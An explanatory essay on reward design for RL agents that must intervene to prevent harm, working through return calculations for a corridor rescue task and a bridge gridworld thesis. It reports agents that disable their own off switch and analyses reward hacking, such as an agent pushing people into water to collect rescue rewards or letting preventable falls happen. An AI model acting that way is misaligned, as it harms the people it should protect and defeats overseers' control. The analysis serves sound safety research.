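# Sparse and Delayed Rewards for Safety Interventions in Reinforcement Learning

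## Safety intervention tasks and the reward that trains the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards. Suppose the agent is a lifeguard robot on the shore, and a person in the water will drown if it does nothing. This is a safety intervention task, in which harm will occur by default but the agent can prevent it by a sequence of actions. The whole sequence (walk to the water, reach the person, pull them out) is the corrective action. The designer gives the agent a reward of 1 on the step when the person is out of the water and 0 on every step before that. A reward that arrives only once, on the step that finishes the corrective action, is a completion reward.

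Research on safety in reinforcement learning has mostly looked at harm that results from risky behaviour, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes the field of safe reinforcement learning in these terms. An agent can avoid some of this harm, such as breaking a vase, by standing still. But standing still does not help in Dargasz's own test environment when people fall off a bridge and drown unless the agent fetches them. In a task like this, the agent's characteristic failure is inactivity, meaning that it never starts or never finishes the corrective action although it could do so in time.

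The completion reward is attractive because it is simple. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. A reward given only for a finished rescue follows this advice and leaves the route and technique to the agent. However, the agent gets no feedback until it has completed a rescue.

### The corridor

A corridor of cells is enough to work out most of this with numbers. The agent starts 6 steps from the person, and on each step it either moves one cell along the corridor or stays put. Reaching the person counts as the rescue and earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The person drowns unless the agent arrives by the deadline, the end of step 10, so the agent can idle for at most four steps.

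An *episode* is one complete run, here from the starting position to the rescue or the drowning. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, that is the agent's cell and the number of steps left. The number of steps matters because an agent six cells away can still succeed with ten steps left but not with five. An *action* is what the agent does on one step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, "always walk towards the person" and "never move" are both policies.

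Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards reduced:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward on step k and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. A reward on step k is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹, so a reward on the first step counts in full. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) uses the same convention. In the corridor γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the person rescues them on step 6 and earns 0.9⁵, about 0.590. If it delays for four steps first, it makes the rescue on step 10 and earns 0.9⁹, about 0.387. An agent that never moves earns 0.

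The *action value* is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and then following a given policy. Suppose the agent is in the starting state and will walk straight to the person after its first step. Moving first is then worth 0.590, while staying put first is worth 0.531 because it delays the rescue to step 7. If the agent's policy is instead never to move, both actions are worth 0, since a single step followed by standing still rescues nobody. The corrective action earns a reward only if the agent completes it, so a learner that evaluates one action at a time under its current policy has no reason to start it.

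### Sparse rewards and delayed rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every step. A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. A completion reward is usually both, but a reward can be one without the other. For example, if an agent is rewarded immediately for pressing a fire alarm during a fire, and fires are rare, the reward is sparse but not delayed. An agent on a production line might instead receive a reward twenty steps after each correct action. These rewards are all delayed, but they are frequent after the first twenty steps.

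*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "delayed reward" both for tasks that give all their reward in a single step, as when a chess program learns only from the result of the game, and for tasks in which each step has its own reward but the agent receives it later. Concentrating the reward in one step usually creates an exploration problem, because the agent has trouble finding the reward at all. Receiving rewards late usually slows learning without changing the agent's final performance.

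Papers differ in how they use "sparse" and "delayed". *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" only for rewards that arrive at the end of an episode, and treats "sparse" as a separate, intermediate category. By these definitions, the corridor's reward is delayed, not sparse. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain that the literature often confounds the two properties. They explain that when rewards are only delayed, actions may still change outcomes very often, but later, whereas when rewards are sparse, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in rare cases.

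*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparsity by the fraction of possible state transitions that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. It calls a reward sparse if that fraction is above zero but far below one, without setting a threshold, and argues that sparsity alone does not reliably indicate how difficult a task is. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) supports this point with experiments on three tasks whose rewards were equally infrequent. The same exploration bonus amplified, equalised or nullified the differences between neural architectures, depending on the task.

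For a safety intervention task, it seems more useful to ask what rewards an untrained agent would encounter. Catacora Ocana and colleagues define a sparse-reward environment as one in which an agent choosing uniformly at random has almost no chance of seeing a reward. They say this can happen when the reward is very far from the starting state, or when it is close by but available for only a few steps. Rescuing a drowning person can involve both difficulties, because the agent has to cross a distance before a deadline, after which the reward no longer exists. Both difficulties are mild in the corridor. With a longer corridor or an earlier deadline, the completion reward would be just as easy to write down, but the agent would be much less likely to find it by chance.

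Delay makes learning harder even after the agent has found a rescue by chance. The reward arrives at step 6, and the agent has to work out that steps 1 to 5 mattered too, which is the credit assignment problem. As Pignatelli and colleagues point out, most methods use closeness in time as a rule of thumb, so they most readily reinforce the actions just before the reward, whether or not those actions were decisive.

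### Gridworlds and the hidden performance function

The corridor is a very small *gridworld*, an environment made of cells in which the agent moves from one cell to an adjacent one. A safety gridworld adds a hazard or temptation to test whether the agent behaves safely. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built an early suite of these for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their grids measured at most 10 by 10 cells, episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and in several environments the agent earned 50 for entering a goal cell and lost 1 on every step. They argued that an algorithm that misbehaves in environments this simple is unlikely to behave well in the real world.

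Each environment in the suite has a reward function, which the agent observes and learns from, and a separate performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designer wanted. The performance function is needed because a high total reward cannot reveal a fault in the reward itself. In the suite's boat race, the agent earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. An agent that steps back and forth on one arrow tile collects as much reward as an agent that sails round the track. Only the performance function, which counts net clockwise progress, shows that the first agent has made no progress. Leike and colleagues call a problem a *specification problem* when the two functions differ and a *robustness problem* when they are identical and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

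The team trained two algorithms that were recent in 2017, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a post that accompanied the paper, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) reported that A2C learned to disable its own off switch while Rainbow did not, that both pushed a box irreversibly into a corner on the way to the goal, and that both coped badly when the test grid differed from the training grid. They called this unsurprising, since nobody had designed either algorithm for such problems. The results are weak evidence about current systems, but the separation of reward from performance remains more relevant.

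The suite also fits safety intervention tasks less well because, as Leike and colleagues remark, an agent that does nothing is safe in its environments. The closest exception is a garden in which each tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out on every step. Things get worse there if the agent is idle, but it can water a dry plant again and has no deadline. In the corridor, doing nothing is the worst the agent can do. A natural performance function there is 1 if the person is alive at the end and 0 if not, with no discounting. Any rescue scores higher than none under both this function and the completion reward. The only difference is that the completion reward gives a higher return for a quicker rescue. Arriving on step 6 or step 10 gives the same performance, but the returns are 0.590 and 0.387.

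### Two reasons for inactivity

If a trained agent stands still until a person drowns, an observer can't tell from that behavior alone whether the reward or the learning failed. Inactivity may earn a higher return than a rescue, in which case the learning worked and the reward is at fault. Or a rescue may earn the higher return, but learning never found a policy that carries it out.

In the corridor as it stands, a rescue earns 0.590 and inactivity earns 0, so only failed learning can explain the drowning. Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every move, perhaps to save the battery. The quickest rescue takes six moves, and their discounted penalties total 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵), or about 0.937, which lowers its return to −0.347. Because inactivity still earns 0, the best policy is now to let the person drown, and a better learning algorithm would only find that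 policy more reliably.

A penalty for acting can also make an agent inactive even when acting is the better policy. In the continuous mountain car task, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. It receives a reward of 100 at the top and, on every step before that, a penalty equal to the square of the force it applies. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes a suboptimal solution in which the car stays at the bottom. The force never exceeds 1, so any climb of fewer than 100 steps earns a positive total reward before discounting. But an agent that has not yet reached the top has seen only the penalties, and the easiest way to reduce them is to stop pushing.

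In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a small model in which an agent may fail to seek a target either because seeking it is not optimal or because the agent gets stuck. The agent chooses one number per episode. It receives an effort penalty that grows with the square of that number, and a reward only if the number falls near the target. When the reward is too small relative to the penalty, staying near zero is optimal. When the reward is large and the rewarded region is narrow, the expected return can have two peaks, one near zero and one near the target. Agents that start close to the zero peak get stuck there, which Vastola, Huang and colleagues call "quitting".

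In the simplest version of the model, with a fixed target at distance b from zero, two peaks are possible only if the variance of the agent's random exploration plus the squared width of the rewarded region is below 4b²/27. Whether there are two then depends on the ratio of reward to effort. Above that value there is always one peak, though it may lie somewhere between zero and the target. The model is much simpler than a rescue, with one action per episode, no feedback along the way, and no learned action values. According to the paper, learned action values would probably ease some of the difficulty. The model shows that quitting can happen when a better policy exists, but not how often it would happen in a task with many steps.

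The division is similar, but not identical, to the one between specification and robustness problems. A reward can differ from the performance function, as the corridor's does over speed, and still make the rescue the best policy. Even then, an agent may not learn that policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that a task typically has many possible rewards whose optimal policies perform equally well on it, and that in the worst case learning slows exponentially with the delay before the reward.

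In a task this small, comparing the return of a hand-written rescue policy with that of the idle agent, both under the training reward, is enough to tell which failure has occurred. If the rescue policy earns more, learning failed. If it earns less, the reward may favour inactivity, but the comparison proves this only if no other rescue policy would earn more than the hand-written one. With the penalty of 0.2 per move, for instance, walking straight to the person earns −0.347, but waiting four steps first earns about −0.227, because the discount shrinks the later penalties. No rescue in the corridor earns more than that, and it is still below the idle agent's 0, so the reward does favour inactivity there.

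## Choosing the event that earns the reward

With one person in the corridor, the rescue is the obvious event to reward. If several people can fall in, or the agent has other work to do, the designer could reward each rescue, give a single reward when nobody remains in the water, subtract something for each death, or give a small reward for every step on which nobody comes to harm.

The corridor already brings out some differences. Let the episode now run for 100 steps whatever happens, with the same discount factor of 0.9 and the same drowning at the end of step 10. Each payment is 1, each death costs 1, and a step counts as free of harm if the person is alive at the end of it. The returns are then:

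| Paid event | Rescue on step 6 | Rescue on step 10 | No rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rescue | 0.590 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Nobody left in the water | 0.590 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Each death (penalty) | 0 | 0 | −0.387 |
| Each step without harm | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.126 |

In every row, a rescue earns more reward than inactivity. Rewarding each rescue and rewarding empty water are equivalent here, because rescuing the only person in the water also empties it. Both favour a quick rescue.

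The death penalty gives the agent no reason to hurry as long as it arrives in time. That matches the corridor's performance function, but most people would still want the agent to be quick. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to help someone who is stuck in the water but cannot drown, a case that Dargasz raises in her thesis. She considers a related design in which each drowning counts as a cost and the designer caps the total. She doubts that this design suits rescues, because a rescue requires the agent to drop one task and take up another, whereas a cap normally limits how the agent does its existing task.

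The effect of rewarding every step without harm depends heavily on when the episode ends. If it ends at the rescue, a rescue on step 6 stops the rewards after six steps, for a return of 4.686, while letting the person drown returns 6.126. The best policy is then to stand next to the person and pull them out at the last possible moment, on step 10, which returns 6.513. Any rescue before step 9 returns less than no rescue. The reward isn't sparse, because it arrives on almost every step, but it still does little to guide an untrained agent, which collects the same nine rewards whatever it does unless it happens to rescue the person.

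Rewarding the agent for steps without harm, or penalizing it for the person's death, makes warning the person at least as good as rescuing them. If the agent is rewarded only for rescues, it gets nothing for shouting a warning before the person falls in, so it does better to keep quiet, let them fall and pull them out.

### The bridge environment

Dargasz had to make this choice in a richer setting. Her master's thesis builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum et al., 2024), in which an agent has to cross a narrow bridge while one person may be drowning and another may be standing in the way. She turned this scenario into a configurable gridworld.

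In the version used for her main results, the grid is 7 by 7 cells, with land at the top and bottom, water in between and a single bridge. The agent must carry a parcel to a tile in the bottom left corner. One person crosses the bridge. Another walks along the lower shore to a dangerous tile at its right-hand edge, seven steps from the delivery tile, and always falls into the water there. Anyone the agent bumps into on the bridge also falls in. Nobody can climb out alone, and a person still in the water after 15 steps drowns and leaves the map.

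On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, stay put, or pull someone out of the water. It can see that a person is in the water but not how long they have left. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. Unlike the agent in the corridor, this one has a task that earns reward whether or not anybody drowns, and it can cause an emergency itself.

For the rescue reward, Dargasz chose to pay when nobody remains in the water. Written out, her formula is:

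R(s, a, s′) = r, if at least one person is on a water tile in s and no person is on a water tile in s′

R(s, a, s′) = 0, otherwise

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and r is a positive number that the designer sets. The reward is therefore zero except on steps when the water goes from having people in it to having none. The agent can earn it more than once per episode if people fall in at different times. In one of her later tests, an agent collected 417 rescue rewards over 396 episodes in which someone needed help.

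### Manufactured emergencies

Dargasz decided against rewarding each individual rescue because she expected that this would teach the agent to push people into the water and collect a reward for pulling them out. Such an agent would seem to be doing its duty, since it would pull everyone out promptly. She didn't test this prediction by training an agent on the per-rescue reward.

The argument describes a form of *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives an example very close to the bridge: a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create messes to clean up.

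An agent rewarded for each rescue can earn a higher return by first putting someone in danger. Suppose Ada is drowning and the agent can pull her out on step 6. Ben is standing next to the agent on a bridge. The agent could instead push Ben in on step 1, pull him out on step 2, and rescue Ada on step 8, still before a deadline of step 10. If each rescue earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, going straight to Ada returns 0.590, while pushing Ben in first returns 1.378 (0.9 for Ben plus 0.478 for Ada), more than twice as much.

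If the reward arrives only when the water is empty, the same detour delays it from step 6 to step 8 and lowers the return from 0.590 to 0.478, so the agent now has a reason to leave Ben alone.

But this works only because Ada is already in the water. If nobody is, the agent can push Ben in on step 1 and pull him out on step 2. The water goes from occupied to empty, so the agent gets a return of 0.9, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. If Ben then goes back to his place on the bridge and the episode continues, the agent can do this every two steps for a return of about 4.74. The two rewards are identical in this situation, so rewarding empty water still leaves the agent an incentive to start an emergency, even though it removes the incentive to add to an existing one.

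Other parts of the thesis's design deal with the remaining problem. One of Dargasz's two agents uses its rescue policy only when someone is already in the water. The other loses 1 for each person it pushes in, so pushing Ben in and pulling him out returns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, a net loss. With that penalty, the detour through Ben when Ada is drowning would be a bad idea even if every rescue were rewarded, since its return would fall from 1.378 to 0.378. The penalty therefore prevents much of the behavior that one might think the choice of rewarded event prevents.

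A penalty of this kind has to specify the ways an agent can cause an emergency. Pushing is easy to specify, but staying silent when a warning would have prevented a fall is harder to detect and penalise, and the agent would benefit from it in the same way.

### What the printed formula rewards

Taken literally, the formula also rewards the agent when the last person in the water drowns, because a person who drowns leaves the map and is therefore no longer on a water tile.

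In the corridor, an idle agent would then earn 0.387 when the person drowns on step 10. A rescue on step 6 would still earn more, at 0.590, but a rescue on step 10 would also earn 0.387. If moving carried a small penalty, or the agent had a parcel to deliver elsewhere, letting the person drown could easily earn more than rescuing them.

With two people, the literal reading can be even worse, because the agent can get a higher return when one person drowns than when it saves both. Suppose one person is four steps to the agent's left and will drown at the end of step 6, and another is two steps to its right and will drown at the end of step 10. If the agent goes left first, it reaches one person on step 4 and the other on step 10. The water is then empty, and the return is 0.387. If it goes right first, it saves that person on step 2 but can't reach the other before step 8. The other person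 drowns on step 6, which empties the water sooner and gives a return of 0.590.

This is a reading of the printed formula, but the experiments probably worked differently. Dargasz's text describes the reward as following a change to a state in which all persons have been rescued, and her scores fit that description better than the formula. When she made people drown at random moments, someone was in the water in all 1,000 test episodes, but the agent collected only 413 to 761 rescue rewards, depending on the chance of drowning. If drownings had also earned the reward, nearly every episode should have produced one. The code presumably contains a check that the formula leaves out.

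Anyone who reuses the formula should add that check, for example by requiring that nobody drowns on the step in question. This still leaves open what the agent should earn if one person drowns and it later rescues the last survivor. Giving the full reward ignores the death, but giving none removes the agent's incentive to save the survivor. Rewarding each rescue handles this case better because every additional survivor adds to the return.

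### Two agents on the bridge

Dargasz compared two ways of training an agent for this environment. The first, a "reason-based artificial moral agent", has separate neural networks for delivering the parcel, for rescuing people, and for predicting which moves would push someone off the bridge. A reasoning component selects which network controls the agent. When someone is in the water, it selects the rescue network, which learned from the rescue reward alone. When someone is on the bridge and nobody needs rescuing, the delivery network stays in control, but a shield (a component that blocks actions that would break a stated safety requirement) keeps the agent from walking into them. A program standing in for a human judge taught the agent to put rescue first whenever it conflicts with the duty not to push anyone off the bridge.

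The other agent has a single network and no reasoning component. It learned from one reward that adds up deliveries, pushes and rescues, with enough weight on the moral part to make rescuing the best policy.

Both agents delivered the parcel in all 1,000 test episodes. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 of the reason-based agent's episodes, and the agent earned 631 rescue rewards. It also pushed 44 people off the bridge. Someone ended up in the water in 874 of the combined-reward agent's episodes, and that agent earned 874 rescue rewards and pushed nobody.

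The reason-based agent pushed people 44 times, which is also the number of episodes in which it registered a conflict between its duties. Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when they stood between it and someone who was drowning, so it was not creating emergencies in order to resolve them. The judge had taught it that such pushes were acceptable. The rescue network had no penalty for pushing either, so the only disadvantage of a push was the extra steps needed to pull the second person out.

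For the combined-reward agent, the penalty for a push was as large as the reward for a rescue, while waiting one step for the bridge to clear reduced the discounted value of the coming rescue by only a tenth. The 15-step timer left enough time to wait. The agent could not see the timer, but during training it had in effect learned how long people last in this particular grid.

The combined-reward agent behaved better on this grid alone. Dargasz prefers the other agent's priorities for deployment, where nobody knows exactly how long a drowning person has, and she regards the learned delay as overfitting to one environment. This objection has some merit, but it is partly an objection to training on a single timer. An agent trained with many drowning times could not have relied on any one. She acknowledges this alternative but leaves the comparison to future work, because the method she used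 to set the combined reward does not apply to random environments.

The order of rescues follows more directly from which event is rewarded. The judge expected the agent to go first to whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network learned to go to the nearest person. If the agent pushed someone in on its way to a rescue, it pulled that person out before continuing. Dargasz finds this unsurprising, since the reward depends on when everyone is out of the water, not on who comes out first.

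Going to the nearest person first is often the fastest way to get everyone out of the water, but it fails in the example with one person on each side, where only going left first saves both. A reward for each rescue would not reliably fix this. If neither person were about to drown, it would also favour the nearer one, because the first reward would arrive sooner. With the actual deadlines, it would favour going left (1.116 against 0.9), but an agent that can't see the deadlines can't tell the two situations apart. Showing the agent the timers would probably help more than changing which event earns the reward. She suggests teaching the reasoning component finer rules about whom to rescue first.

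### Waiting for the fall, and when the episode ends

The gap between 631 and 874 arose because the combined-reward agent encountered more emergencies, not because either agent was better at rescuing. Both earned a rescue reward in every episode in which someone needed help. Dargasz watched the combined-reward agent and found that, instead of delivering the parcel, it walked to the dangerous tile and waited there for the person to fall in. The reason-based agent carried on with its delivery until someone was in the water, and it often finished before the fall.

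Finishing early apparently ended the episode, so the test recorded neither the fall nor what happened to the person afterwards. The two totals therefore aren't counts of lives saved. A fairer performance function would count the people alive after the same number of steps in every episode.

Waiting at the site of the predicted fall was a sensible response in this grid, because the fall was certain and the agent had no action that would warn anyone. Dargasz again objects that the agent had learned a detail of one environment, and it did much worse when she moved the dangerous tile. If the place of the fall varied unpredictably, waiting at one spot would delay the parcel without helping anyone. But a lifeguard also stands where people tend to get into trouble, and few would call that overfitting. It seems more worrying that the combined reward would give the agent the same reason to wait even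 if it could prevent the fall. Preventing a fall earns nothing under this reward, so we cannot tell from the observed behaviour whether the agent is making the best of an unavoidable accident or would let a preventable one happen to earn the reward.

The agent also had to choose between waiting and delivering only because delivering the parcel ended the episode. The delivery tile is seven steps from the dangerous tile, and a person in the water lasts 15 steps. If the episode had continued, the agent could have delivered the parcel and still reached the person in time.

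Another of the thesis's environments, with two bridges and a person in the water who cannot drown, shows the effect of ending the episode more clearly. When Dargasz placed the combined-reward agent next to its delivery tile, it stepped around the tile and went to the person first. She thinks it probably did this because reaching the tile ended the episode and with it any chance of a rescue reward. The reason-based agent did not learn to avoid the tile, because its rescue network had trained in episodes that ended only when everyone was out of the water.

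Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and a rescue earns 2, with γ still 0.9. The agent is one step from the delivery tile. It can reach the person on step 6 either by crossing the tile or by taking an equally short route around it.

- If delivery ends the episode, stepping on the tile returns 1. Going around it, rescuing the person on step 6 and coming back to deliver on step 11 returns 1.181 + 0.349 = 1.530, so the agent avoids the tile.
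- If the episode continues after the delivery, the agent can cross the tile on step 1 and rescue the person on step 6, for a return of 1 + 1.181 = 2.181. Avoiding the tile now only loses reward.

The detour would be pointless in a deployed robot, which would keep picking up and delivering parcels all day. Dargasz therefore attributes the detour to the training episodes rather than to the design of either agent.

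The avoided tile is a different problem from rewarding each rescue, although both produce behaviour that nobody asked for. *AI Finds A Way* separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the training environment is too loosely constrained. Designers generally fix a flawed reward by changing what the agent is rewarded for, and a loose environment by changing its rules. The avoided tile fits the second category better, because stopping delivery from ending the episode fixes it without changing the rewards for parcel and rescue. The same work calls the boundary between the categories fuzzy, since rewards and environment together specify the task. The rule for ending an episode is close to that boundary because it determines which future rewards the agent can still collect.

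It also determines which penalties the agent can escape. Suppose the example has a penalty for death instead of the rescue reward, given when the person drowns on step 10, and delivery again ends the episode. Delivering at once returns 1 and ends the episode before the person drowns, while rescuing the person first and delivering on step 11 returns only 0.349. With the rescue reward, the agent avoided the delivery tile to keep the episode going, but now its best policy is to deliver at once and leave the person in the water. A larger penalty would not change this, because the agent never incurs it.

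Running every episode for a fixed number of steps, long enough to include the deadline, removes both distortions. However, an agent rewarded for rescues can then keep pushing people in and pulling them out until the episode ends, so rewarding rescues in fixed-length episodes also requires the penalty for pushing.

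## Checking whether acting is the best policy

Once the designer has chosen which event earns the reward and when an episode ends, the corridor is small enough to find the best policy by hand before training. The calculation works backwards from the person. An agent one step away can earn a reward of 1 on its next step. The same reward is worth 0.9 from two steps away, 0.81 from three, and 0.590 from the starting cell. Each step spent staying put multiplies these values by 0.9, or reduces them to 0 if the agent then runs out of time. So if moving carries no penalty and nothing else earns a reward, walking straight to the person is the best policy wherever a rescue is still possible, and an agent that stays put there must have failed to learn it.

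This holds beyond corridors. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) proves that in a task with one starting state and one rewarded goal state, which ends the episode, every optimal policy takes a shortest path. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) notes that when movement is deterministic, the number of steps to the goal can be calculated from a state's value under such a reward. The backward calculation takes longer when the goal is farther away. According to *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), the number of sweeps over the states equals the distance from the start to the goal, which is six in the corridor.

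### Discounting

With γ equal to 1, every rescue by the end of step 10 earns 1. An agent that leaves at once therefore earns the same as one that idles for four steps first, and training may produce either. *Exercises 06*, a university exercise sheet, describes a similar case without a deadline. A robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and its designer maximises the undiscounted total. The robot shows no improvement because any robot that eventually escapes earns the maximum, however long it wanders. The corridor's deadline restores some incentive to hurry, since arriving on step 11 earns nothing, but delay before the deadline still doesn't reduce the reward.

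An uncertain deadline can have the same effect as a discount factor. Suppose the person has a 10% chance of drowning at the end of each step instead of a fixed time limit. An agent with γ = 1 that arrives on step 6 then finds them alive with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590, the same number as before. Arriving sooner raises that probability, so the agent has a reason to hurry even without discounting.

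Discounting can also make an agent hurry too much. Suppose a quick approach reaches the person on step 6 but succeeds only 70% of the time, while a careful approach takes until step 10 and always succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the quick approach has an expected return of 0.7 × 0.590 = 0.413 and the careful one 0.387, so the best policy is the quick approach, even though it fails 30% of the time and is only four steps faster. The careful approach has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.915.

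*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises this result to tasks with a time limit and a pass-or-fail reward at the end. A policy that remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 maximises the chance of success and, among policies with that same chance, minimises the number of steps. Most people would want a lifeguard to have these priorities in this order. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task, and 0.9 is too low in the example above.

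### The cost of moving

Now let each move cost c, while standing still remains free. Walking straight to the person returns

0.590 − c(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) = 0.590 − 4.69c

Doing nothing has a return of 0, so acting is the better policy only if c is below 0.590 / 4.69, or about 0.126. Waiting before acting doesn't change this threshold, because it shrinks the reward and the costs by the same factor.

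The threshold depends strongly on where the agent stands:

| Steps to the person | Value of the rescue | Cost of the moves | Acting pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000c | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.900c | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 2.710c | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 3.439c | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 4.095c | 0.160 |
| 6 | 0.590 | 4.686c | 0.126 |

When the penalty per move, c, is 0.15, the best policy rescues the person from five steps away but ignores them from six. A designer who tested the reward only with the agent near the water would miss this problem. A smaller penalty or a larger rescue reward would fix it. From the starting cell, the rescue reward must exceed about 7.94c, so the earlier penalty of 0.2 per move would require a reward above 1.59.

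The calculation has to use the same discount factor as the training. Without discounting, six moves cost 6c and the threshold is 1/6, about 0.167. A cost of 0.15 passes the check with γ at 1, where the rescue returns 0.1, but fails it with γ at 0.9, where the rescue returns −0.112. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose checking reward functions by comparing the returns of a few imagined episodes. They leave out the discount on the grounds that it usually doesn't belong in the specification of an episodic task, though they note that nearly all the papers they reviewed discount anyway, to help deep reinforcement learning work. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging whether a reward expresses what people want, but it can lead to wrong predictions about what a trained agent will do.

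The threshold also depends on the length of a time step. If the designer splits every step in half, so that the rescue takes twelve moves, but keeps γ at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.044 per half-step, or 0.087 per original move. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten papers they studied most closely thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so readers could not do this calculation for the other nine from the published text alone.

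### Attempts that can fail

A rescue attempt may fail. Suppose the agent has one chance to pull the person out when it arrives, and the pull succeeds with probability p. The expected return of trying is 0.590p − 4.69c, which is positive only if c is below 0.126p.

Without a movement penalty, a failed attempt and inactivity both return 0, so any chance of success makes trying the better policy. A movement penalty makes a failed attempt return less than inactivity, a ranking few people would agree with. With the penalty c at 0.05, success returns 0.356, a failed attempt returns −0.234 and inactivity returns 0.

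Knox and colleagues have a check that fits this situation well. The designer picks an outcome that inaction produces for certain, together with the good and bad outcomes of taking a risk, and solves for the probability of success at which the two choices are worth the same:

0 = p × 0.356 + (1 − p) × (−0.234)

This gives a p of about 0.40. Below that, the best policy is to leave the person in the water. The designer can ask whether anyone would accept a robot that declines a rescue with a 30% chance of success to save its battery. If the robot should attempt a rescue even with a 5% chance of success, c has to be below 0.0063, a twentieth of the value that seemed safe when every rescue succeeded.

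Knox and colleagues applied the check to published reward functions for self-driving cars, where staying parked is the safe choice. Of the ten papers they studied closely, nine gave enough information for the check. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a drive that crashes halfway above a car that never leaves its parking space. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one was from a racing game, where there was no reason to require it. These rewards favored acting too strongly, whereas in a rescue, where standing still leads to the harm, the worry is that the break-even probability is too high.

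They also discuss an objection to strict rewards that applies here. Since p depends on the agent's current skill, a beginner that fails most of its attempts may correctly learn that trying isn't worthwhile yet, and then never improve. They suggest keeping the intended reward as the definition of the task and softening the penalty only temporarily during training.

### A parcel in the other direction

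Most agents will also have ordinary work to do. Suppose there is a delivery tile two steps from the start, on the side away from the person, and a delivery earns a reward of 1. A rescue earns R, there is again no penalty for moving, γ is 0.9, and the episode is long enough for the agent to do both jobs.

Suppose first that delivery ends the episode. Delivering on step 2 returns 0.9, and the person drowns. Rescuing the person on step 6 returns 0.590R, and the agent then needs eight steps to reach the delivery tile, where it arrives on step 14 and collects another 0.9¹³, or 0.254. The rescue comes first if

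0.590R + 0.254 > 0.9, so R > 0.646 / 0.590 ≈ 1.09

A rescue worth exactly as much as a parcel is therefore not enough, and the agent lets the person drown.

If the episode continues after the delivery, the agent can deliver on step 2, turn round and reach the person on step 10, just before the deadline. That returns 0.9 + 0.387R. An immediate rescue still returns 0.590R + 0.254, so it is the better policy only if

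(0.590 − 0.387)R > 0.646, so R > 0.646 / 0.203 ≈ 3.18

The agent needs a much larger reward, 3.18, to go straight to the person, but the increase only makes the rescue happen sooner. An agent that delivers first still rescues the person afterwards, so any positive R is enough if the designer only wants the person alive at the end. If the deadline were step 9, delivering first would make the rescue impossible, and the threshold would drop back to 1.09.

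But arriving on the last possible step leaves no margin for error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person can only hold out until step 9, and the agent can't tell. If R is 2, delivering first has an expected return of 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.387 × 2 = 1.520, against 1.181 + 0.254 = 1.435 for going straight to the person. So even though a rescue is worth two parcels, the best policy is to deliver the parcel earlier and accept a 20% chance that the person dies. Going straight to the person is the best policy only if R exceeds about 2.30.

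### The ethical embedding

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) automates the search for such a threshold. It keeps three rewards separate at first: R₀ for the agent's ordinary task, a normative reward R_N that is negative when the agent breaks a rule, and an evaluative reward R_E that is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher expected return in R_N or in R_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest expected return in R₀ of any ethical policy.

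The agent then trains on a single reward, R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where w is the *ethical weight*. The designer must find a w for which every optimal policy under the combined reward is ethical-optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this step the *ethical embedding* and prove that a suitable weight exists if there is at least one ethical policy. If an unethical policy is optimal at some weight, raising the weight enough makes an ethical policy score higher. The designer therefore only has to find the unethical policy that needs the largest weight and set w above it.

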